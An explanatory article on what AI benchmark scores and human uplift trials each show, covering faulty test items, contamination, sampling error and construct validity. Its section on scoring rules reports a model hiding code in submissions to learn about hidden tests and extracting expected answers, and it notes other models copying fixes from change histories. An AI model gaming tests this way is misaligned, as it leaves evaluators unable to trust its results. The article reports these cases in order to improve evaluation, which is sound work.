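# What benchmark scores and human uplift studies each establish about an AI model

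## Background: three claims about a model and two ways to test them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Evaluators run it on a large language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, and publish the score. An uplift study is a controlled comparison of how well two groups of people do the same task, one with access to an AI system and one without. Developers, governments and customers use both kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is useful or dangerous and on what terms to release it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act now mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and that state laws in New York and California provide for public reporting of safety evaluations.

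People can easily conclude more from one test score than it supports. Suppose a company gives its new model a written exam in small-engine repair, with 200 multiple-choice questions like those a trade school might set. The model answers 180 correctly, a score of 90%. A newspaper reports that the model knows engine repair. An investor says that it can repair engines. A hardware shop offers the model to customers on a tablet, expecting that they will now be able to fix their own lawnmowers.

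These are three different claims. The newspaper's claim is about knowledge, meaning that the model can give the right answer when someone asks the right question. The investor claims that the model can get a dead engine running without human help, using whatever tools it can operate. The shop's claim is about uplift, meaning that amateurs who have the model get more engines running than they would without it.

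The exam is direct evidence of knowledge but only weak evidence for the other two claims. A model may reliably pick "stale fuel" from four options and still be unable to work through a real fault, where nobody supplies the options. Even a model that could do the entire job provides no uplift to a customer who ignores its advice. People may also gain a good deal from a model that could never finish a repair on its own, because they can do the inspection and physical work that it can't.

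Benchmarks can test what a model does alone when the whole task can be done entirely on a computer. For example, a benchmark can consist of programming problems with automatic checks on each finished program. But even a benchmark with realistic problems leaves out the people the work would affect, such as a shop's customers.

### How a benchmark run works

Benchmarks follow much the same steps. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, sets them out for outside evaluators. Software puts an item (one question or problem) into a prompt, the text the model receives. The model answers, and a grader marks the answer. For multiple-choice questions, a few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. For open-ended questions, the grader is often a second language model that follows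 a rubric, a written account of what an answer must contain to earn each mark. The score is usually the average mark across all items.

Evaluators have to choose how to score even a single item. A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so evaluators often run several trials per item. If a model correctly answers a question about a flooded carburettor in two trials out of five, taking the mean gives it 0.4 for that item, requiring a majority of correct trials gives it 0, and accepting any success gives it 1. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document which rule they used, because the rule affects what the test measures.

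The harness is the software around the model during the test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and budget. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and practice that evaluators use to draw out what a model can do. Both can change a score substantially. If the prompt for the repair exam allows only a letter as the answer, the model might score 78%; with room to reason first, it might score 90%, although its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same in both runs. Poor elicitation can therefore hide an ability. NAAIMES also warns of the opposite error, where evaluators fit their prompts and settings too closely to the test. A score is a model's result on a benchmark under stated conditions.

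Most readers look to a benchmark score for evidence of a capability, which is what a model can do across a range of tasks. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, examines one step of that inference. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. On the repair exam, the 90% score is the model's accuracy on 200 particular questions. Its accuracy on every question a trade school might set has to be estimated, and even that estimate covers only answering questions, not repairing an engine.

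NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks as a common instrument, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but states that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES excludes human uplift studies from the scope of its guidance.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers running an uplift study first decide whose performance matters, then recruit a sample of those people or the nearest substitutes they can find. The strongest uplift studies are randomized trials, in which chance alone decides who gets the AI system. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one of these studies were randomized trials with at least two groups. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

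To measure uplift in engine repair, researchers might recruit amateurs who have never taken a motor apart and randomly choose which of them get the model. Everyone receives a lawnmower engine with the same fault, the same tools and one afternoon to fix it. An assessor who doesn't know who had the model then pulls each starter cord to see whether the engine runs. The researchers subtract the success rate of the group without the model from that of the group with it.

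The subtraction estimates the model's effect because a coin toss decided which amateurs got the model. An amateur can attempt a first repair only once, either with the model or without it, so researchers use the other group's results to estimate how the missing attempt would have gone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in dexterity, patience and everything else that might matter, so access to the model is the only systematic difference between them. If the amateurs had chosen for themselves, the keener ones might have picked the model, and the researchers would have mistaken the effect of keenness for an effect of the model.

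The control group is the group without access to the AI system under study, but it usually has other resources. In safety testing, its members can often use the basic internet, according to McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Paskov and colleagues also found control groups with access to human experts or to different software. The measured uplift depends on which resources the control group has. Suppose 70 in 100 amateurs repair their engine with the model, compared with 40 in 100 with a search engine and 15 in 100 with only a printed manual. The uplift is 30 percentage points over the search engine and 55 over the manual, although the model and its exam score are the same in both comparisons. Uplift therefore has to be defined relative to a stated alternative, as the difference in people's performance caused by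 access to an AI system.

### The two quantities side by side

Write *n* for the number of items and *sᵢ* for the model's mark on item *i*, averaged over trials if there were several. For one model version in one harness:

Score = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*) / *n*

For one group of people, one task and one stated alternative:

Uplift = (mean outcome of people with access) − (mean outcome of people without access)

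Evaluators write the prompts for a benchmark, usually with care, and no user has to understand the replies or act on them. In an uplift study, the participants write the prompts, interpret the replies and act on them, and they sometimes do these things badly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes such trials as measuring the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

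The score also lacks a comparison group. Many benchmarks include a human result for reference, such as the average mark of qualified mechanics on the repair exam. This compares the model with people, but it doesn't show how people perform with the model or how those same people would have done without it. The workshop study also measures a practical outcome, whether the engine runs, while the benchmark only grades answers.

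The word "uplift" suggests improvement, but the difference it refers to can be zero or negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary label and prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't presume that people do better.

The model's score on the repair exam is compatible with any of these results. In the table below, the control group always has a search engine and repairs 40 engines per 100 people. The studies are hypothetical and large enough that chance doesn't affect the results.

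| Exam score | Repairs per 100 with the model | Repairs per 100 without it | Uplift | In the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70 | 40 | +30 points | Finding the fault is the hard part, and the model's advice is clear |
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 0 | Finding the fault is easy, and loosening a seized bolt is hard |
| 90% | 32 | 40 | −8 points | The model gives a confident wrong diagnosis |
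| 75% | 55 | 40 | +15 points | A weaker model replies in short steps with checks between them |

A result of zero does not necessarily mean that the advice was poor. In the seized-bolt case, the model may be right every time, but the obstacle is the manual work. The result could also be zero because the search engine turns up the same advice. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If half the amateurs have some experience with bicycles and repair 15 more engines per 100 with the model, while the complete beginners repair 15 fewer, the study finds an average effect of zero. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers examine such differences alongside the main average.

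A negative result is more surprising when the model answers nine in ten questions correctly, but it can happen because exam questions describe the fault clearly and amateurs may not. An amateur might type only "it won't start", and the model names the most common cause. The amateur then strips a working carburettor and runs out of time, while someone in the control group, who is less sure of the cause, tries a new spark plug first and fixes the fault in ten minutes.

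The weaker model in the last row knows less about engines, but it asks for the missing facts (how old is the fuel, does the engine turn over at all?) and then suggests a single step to try. An exam made of complete questions gives no marks for that habit. Real systems can show a similar gap between solo and joint performance. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximizing a model's accuracy on its own could reduce what the human and the model achieved together, because people had trouble predicting a highly complex model. The paper argues for a change in how the field tests models, and the finding it cites shows that this reduction can happen but not how often. Because it can happen, a ranking by score should not be read as a ranking by uplift.

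### Why a low score stopped being enough

Conclusions drawn from a low score used to be easier to defend. If a model provides less information about engines than the first page of search results, even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit what it can do, amateurs probably have little to gain from it. Similarly, METR recounts that for some years companies could help rule out the risk of a model enabling serious harm by citing biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts.

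By 2025, developers could no longer point to low scores for reassurance, because models were outscoring experts on many of these tests, including virologists on questions from their own specialities. But high scores did not show whether an untrained person could turn a model's answers into practical success. Researchers began to test this directly with people, including 153 novices in a laboratory. Kulveit and colleagues observe that tests for dangerous capabilities are essentially tests of a human and an AI system working together, since the feared misuse involves both.

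### Which model the result belongs to

Both formulas describe a particular model version, and a product name is often too vague to identify one.

A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, taken during or after training. If the company ran its repair exam on an early checkpoint, the 90% is that checkpoint's score, even if the finished product has the same name.

A pinned release is a dated model version that the provider promises not to change. Some model names instead point to whatever version is newest. If the workshop study used one of these, an amateur who joined in June might get different advice from one who joined in March.

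The deployment setting is everything around the weights when the model is in use: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), tools, safeguards against harmful requests, the reasoning budget, the serving software, the company running the model and the users. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

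## Checking that a benchmark score is sound

Even when a reader knows which model version and harness produced a score, the score can mislead. The answer key may contain mistakes, the questions may have been in the model's training data, or the scoring rule may give credit to work that doesn't deserve it. Luck also affects the score, especially on a short test. It makes sense to check for luck last, because the usual error calculation assumes that every mark is right. A score that passes all these checks may still not measure the ability the benchmark is named for.

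### Item errors

Programming benchmarks provide some of the best-documented cases. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that AI developers long used to report progress in coding. Each problem comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. The change must pass automated tests that the model can't see, some of which check the fix while others check that nothing else has broken.

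OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked anything they flagged. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults that the first review had missed.

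The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that requires a detail missing from the problem description. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the description doesn't include. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

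Both faults lower scores. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are probably more common among those than in the rest of the set. Applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark would therefore probably overstate how much bad tests lower scores. The audit would also seldom have included problems whose tests accept bad work, because those tests turn failures into passes.

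In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July it had audited that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. One, in which AI agents inspected and ran the code and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). The other, in which five engineers looked at each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

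Some of the faults here lower scores and others raise them. Overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements and misleading prompts make good solutions fail. Low-coverage tests, which check too little, let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

The best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests can explain at most 4.1%. By the engineers' higher counts, the model passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark, of which low-coverage tests can explain at most 9.4%. On either count, some of the passes came on tasks whose main fault should have caused a failure. A model might have used the style of the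 surrounding code to guess what the hidden tests required, or it might already have known the answer.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a different weakness, which was that many of its problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after people had checked them, was higher. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. This makes sense if the errors mostly caused good answers to be marked wrong for every model. The errors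 would therefore have mattered little to someone who used the old scores only to rank models, but would have misled anyone who used them to judge how much research mathematics was still out of reach.

An audit that looks only at failures will mostly find faults that lower scores. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked both failures and successes on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as running programs) must get the code behind a published paper working and report its results. They went through the agents' logs, looking for right answers that the grader had marked wrong, and for answers marked correct that came from a faulty method or had simply been read from a file left in the folder. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Most of these problems had been hard to see earlier because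 weaker agents had not got far enough to run into them. A benchmark that seemed sound when models scored 20% therefore needs to be checked again when they score 90%.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. It raises scores, and the risk is widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

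One way to detect contamination is to prompt the model to reproduce the test. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem with its reference fix and had 15 turns to get the same details from the model being tested, adjusting its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Because GPT-5's questions might have revealed the answer, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

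A successful recitation is good evidence that the model was exposed to that item, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. A failed attempt shows little, since a model can benefit from having seen a solution without being able to repeat it. OpenAI also had evidence that bears more directly on the score. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible to solve from the description. Broken items like these can help reveal exposure, because a model that solves one has probably used information from outside the description. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was probably introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which it could only have learned in training.

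Evaluators can also keep the test private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and normally reports scores on the others. This does more to prevent exposure than to detect it. To detect exposure, an evaluator has to compare scores on public and private problems of similar difficulty and look for a drop on the private ones. FrontierMath is poorly suited to this comparison because its hardest tier has only two public problems. It is also not equally private for every developer, since OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Keeping problems private also prevents outside readers from spotting mistakes in them.

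A model can't solve new items by recalling a published solution, although it may have seen a similar one. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that when the organisers tried existing systems, they got confident proofs of all ten, of which two passed expert review. OpenAI ran a model still in training, with human mathematicians working alongside it, and believed that at least six of its proofs were likely to be correct. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in one of the six. With only ten items, First Proof is a very short test, experts have to mark it by hand, and its items are no longer new once the solutions are published. If a model does worse on new items than on old ones, the new ones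 may also just be harder.

None of these methods detects a model that finds the answer during the test. Epoch AI researchers warn that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset or a page that reprints part of it, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' own change histories. OpenAI's recitation probe had earlier found much less contamination on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified, but it could not have detected this kind of copying, which evaluators have to find by reading the logs.

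### Scoring rules and cheating

An evaluator who finds such copying has to decide how to score it, and that decision can affect the result more than anything the model completed without cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

The figures are 50% time horizons. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Models usually succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a 50% success rate. A horizon of 11 hours means the model is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. It does not measure how long the model runs.

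METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

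A single set of runs can give three horizons. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Task length for a person | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if cheating passes | Success rate if discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
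| 4 hours | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 80% | 50% (4 attempts) |
| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% | no data |

If cheating counts as failure, success falls from 80% on 4-hour tasks to 20% on 16-hour tasks, and the 50% time horizon is about 8 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops to 50%, so the horizon lies beyond the longest task and any figure for it is an extrapolation. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the horizon is about 16 hours, but that estimate depends on four attempts, and no attempts at 64-hour tasks remain to check it against.

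METR's actual estimates also vary widely with how cheating is counted. Its standard method counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

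Each rule involves a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure means assuming that the model would never have succeeded, so the score is too low if it cheated on tasks it could have solved. Discarding those attempts means assuming that they would have gone like the others, so the score is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work that is useless to someone who wanted a working program. Counting it as failure seems the best default for a claim about doing the task as set, but even that score depends on catching the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under every rule.

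METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software work based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers who see a single time horizon for a model that cheats often should ask for the cheating rate and the figures under the other rules.

Smaller gaps in the data raise the same issue. The Decoder reports that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A model that passed 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it did on the 23 problems that never ran.

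### Sampling error

Even if a benchmark's questions are correct, the model has not seen them and the marking is fair, a score still depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers often have to work out this uncertainty themselves.

Treat the items as a random sample from a wider population of similar questions, and let *p* be the share the model gets right. A single mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and its variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent marks divides the variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the model's accuracy on the whole population:

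Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that gets 60 of 100 items correct has *p* = 0.6, so the variance of the score on one item is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0024, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 9.6 points, so it runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

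The standard error formula can make a score look more certain than it is. Items that share a source, like the 500 SWE-bench problems from 12 projects, tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than 500 unrelated problems would. The formula is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. One agent that Nadgir and colleagues tested solved all 39 tasks in their corrected benchmark, which gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent were certain to solve any further task. They instead used a Wilson interval, which still works for such scores. For a perfect score, its lower limit is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), here 39/42.84, or 91.0%. The next four agents each solved 38 tasks (97.4%), with intervals from 86.8% to 99.5%, so accuracy is not a sound basis for choosing between these agents.

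### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 items right and model B gets 68. If each had taken a different test, the standard error of the gap would combine both models' errors, giving √(0.0024 + 0.0022), or 6.8 points. The 95% interval for the gap would be about 8 ± 13 points, which includes zero.

But the models took the same test. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from whether the authors happened to pick hard questions, and hard questions pull both scores down together. An item-by-item comparison removes that shared part. Suppose the marks break down like this:

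| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 58 | 2 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

The two models are both right or both wrong on 88 of the items, so the gap comes from the other 12, which B wins by 10 to 2. If each item counts as +1 when only B is right, −1 when only A is right and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.08. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, 0.12 − 0.0064 = 0.1136, and the standard error is √(0.1136/100), or 3.4 points. The interval for the gap now runs from about 1.4 to 14.6 points, which excludes zero even though the two totals are the same as before.

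Pairing reduces the standard error more when the models agree on more items. If A alone were right on 19 items and B alone on 27, the gap would still be 8 points, but the standard error would be 6.7, and pairing would have barely reduced it. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two totals on a leaderboard, so evaluators should publish each model's mark on every item.

When only total scores are available, the gap between them has to be judged with the wider standard error, which treats the two sets of results as independent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. With 500 problems, the standard error of that gap is about 2.6 points under this assumption, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI still concluded that gains on this benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen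 in training. A standard error accounts for chance variation but not for contamination or a faulty test, however many items the test has.

### Repeated runs

Running each item several times makes a small benchmark look larger. Five runs of 100 items produce 500 marks. If a model scores 60%, using *n* = 500 in the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 4.9. This is usually wrong, because asking about the same seized bolt five times shows how consistently the model answers questions about seized bolts but doesn't test it on any other kind of fault.

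The variance of a score has two parts. Some of it comes from differences between items, because the model is more likely to get some right than others. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same item. With *k* runs per item:

Standard error = √((variance between items + variance within items / *k*) / *n*)

More runs reduce only the variance within items. If a model always gets the same 60 items right and the same 40 wrong, that variance is zero, and the standard error stays at 4.9 points however many runs there are. More typically, the total variance of 0.24 might split into 0.18 between items and 0.06 within them, in which case five runs would lower the standard error from 4.9 to 4.4 points. The figure of 2.2 points would be correct only if every item were equally hard for the model. An evaluator should average the runs of each item first, then calculate the standard error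 from the 100 averages.

Repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the uncertainty about a model's accuracy on those particular 100 questions, the narrower of the two quantities that NIST distinguishes. They also measure consistency, which a single run can't. Nadgir and colleagues ran five more trials on each of five agents to see how often an agent got the same verdict on the same task. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, although results from five agents are only weak evidence of a pattern.

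## Deciding what knowledge or skill a score shows

Suppose the repair exam's answer key is right, the model had never seen the questions, and the 90% score is reported with an accurate margin of error. The newspaper's claim that the model knows engine repair still needs an argument, because engine repair involves much more than the exam's 200 questions cover.

Psychologists had this problem long before language models existed, since nobody can observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly either. They call what they want to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is claimed to measure. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of it, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

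### Five kinds of validity

A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark for "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. The model reads an invented conversation among several people, then answers questions about what each of them believes. This benchmark has face validity, but that is weak evidence that it measures theory of mind, because a model might find the answers through patterns in the wording without keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

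Content validity means that a test's items cover all the important parts of the ability being tested. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. The competition's problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are hard for language models.

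Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree. Models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school math word problems, than on GSM8K itself. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. The two sets could still rank the models in the same order, as the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath largely did.

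A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't also track things the test isn't about. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied tasks that early language models did poorly on. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a standard statistical method to look for the abilities behind scores on these tasks. One factor dominated the results, and it appeared to reflect model size. Similarly, if a school gave arithmetic and vocabulary tests to children of all ages, both sets of scores would largely reflect age.

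Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) gives the example of someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person needs evidence that models with higher reasoning scores are better at filling in tax forms.

Bio-Probe, an internal OpenAI test, comes closer to a real outcome than most benchmarks do because its right answers come from experiments rather than an examiner's opinion. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. But OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help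 researchers decide which hypotheses to test. Establishing criterion validity for that purpose would require showing that researchers choose better hypotheses with the models that score higher. Even then, the size of the benefit would remain unknown without a control group.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues report that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed present any evidence of construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clear misfits, leaving 522. Then 29 specialists checked those by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded how the authors defined the ability, where the test items came from, how the scoring worked and what the authors concluded.

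Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, so two sound benchmarks of it could rank the same models differently. In 61.2% of papers, the ability was a composite of several others, and an average score can hide differences between them. A model might score 90% on the repair exam by getting every question about tools right and a fifth of the questions about diagnosis wrong.

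Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% consisted entirely of artificial ones. Another 12.3% took all their items from conveniently available datasets. Only 31.2% of papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is roughly the first step in checking criterion validity.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many that developers now cite in safety reports. It measures how often authors justify their claims, not how often the claims are true, so a paper that gives no argument for its benchmark's validity may still contain a good benchmark.

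### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark. Many benchmarks give evidence of this ability, each with its own faults, so combining them should give a better estimate than relying on one.

Social scientists use latent factor models to explain the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved abilities. Computer scientists use scaling laws, formulas that predict an AI model's performance from its size (the number of weights) and the scale of its training. Kearns argues that latent factor models ignore the AI model's size, so the abilities they produce often turn out to be proxies for size. Scaling-law methods include size but don't account for measurement error, as latent factor models do, so they fit the peculiarities of whichever benchmarks they start from.

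A small calculation shows how size can look like an ability. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly. Suppose that across many models, scores on a logic test and a poetry test each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size. The two tests will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, even if size is the only thing that connects them. If the observed correlation is 0.90, the part that size doesn't explain is:

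(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47

The correlation between logic and poetry scores is much weaker among models of the same size, so a researcher who saw only the 0.90 correlation might mistake the two for practically one ability.

Kearns's structured capabilities model separates size from ability by using two layers. In simplified form:

Ability = effect of model size + whatever size doesn't explain

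Score = effect of the abilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model and the two alternatives to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The structured model fitted better than latent factor models on measures that penalise needless complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its ability estimates predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach. Kearns accepts both the better fit and the better predictions as evidence of validity. Prediction is the more demanding test, because a method that has only fitted the quirks of its own data will do badly on new benchmarks.

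The approach has trouble with errors that benchmarks share. Suppose that each benchmark's estimate of an ability is typically off by *σ* points and that the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of *r*. For an average over *m* benchmarks:

Typical error = *σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *m*)

With *σ* = 10 and unrelated errors, averaging ten benchmarks reduces the typical error to 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because all ten benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, the typical error is 6.1 points, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 5.5. A shared flaw can even improve predictions of an unseen benchmark, because that benchmark has the flaw too. Predicting another benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than predicting something outside benchmarks.

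The method also needs scores from many models of known size, and companies often don't disclose the size of their leading commercial models. The statistics can show that scores on a group of tasks rise and fall together, but a person has to look at those tasks and decide what to call the ability they share, such as "reasoning."

### Stating in advance how abilities relate

Freiesleben thinks researchers should define the term for an ability before they write a test of it. The idea comes from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of stated relations among abilities and between those abilities and observable performance.

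For reasoning, Freiesleben starts with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an established account of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. A researcher following Freiesleben's procedure first lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. They also predict that reasoning scores will rise with working memory and have no relation to emotional intelligence.

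Next, the researcher builds a benchmark for each task. Each benchmark has to cover its task properly and agree with independent benchmarks of the same task. If people will use the score as a guide to real work, the score also has to predict performance on that work. The researcher then takes a weighted average of the task scores to get the reasoning score. Finally, the researcher checks whether scores across many models show the predicted relations, and revises the benchmarks or the network if they don't.

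Freiesleben would count a match between the predicted and observed correlations as evidence that the benchmark measures reasoning, as defined in the network, and a mismatch as evidence against it. For example, if a model did extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, the result would conflict with a theory in which the two are positively correlated.

On Borsboom's strict causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much for language models, because researchers have mostly traced narrow behaviours such as addition, rather than broad abilities, to identifiable parts of a network. Messick and Kane take a looser view and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that their view gives little help in working out what an abstract ability is. That seems right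 for "reasoning" or "morality", but it matters less for a narrow claim about diagnosing carburettor faults, where mechanics already agree on what success is.

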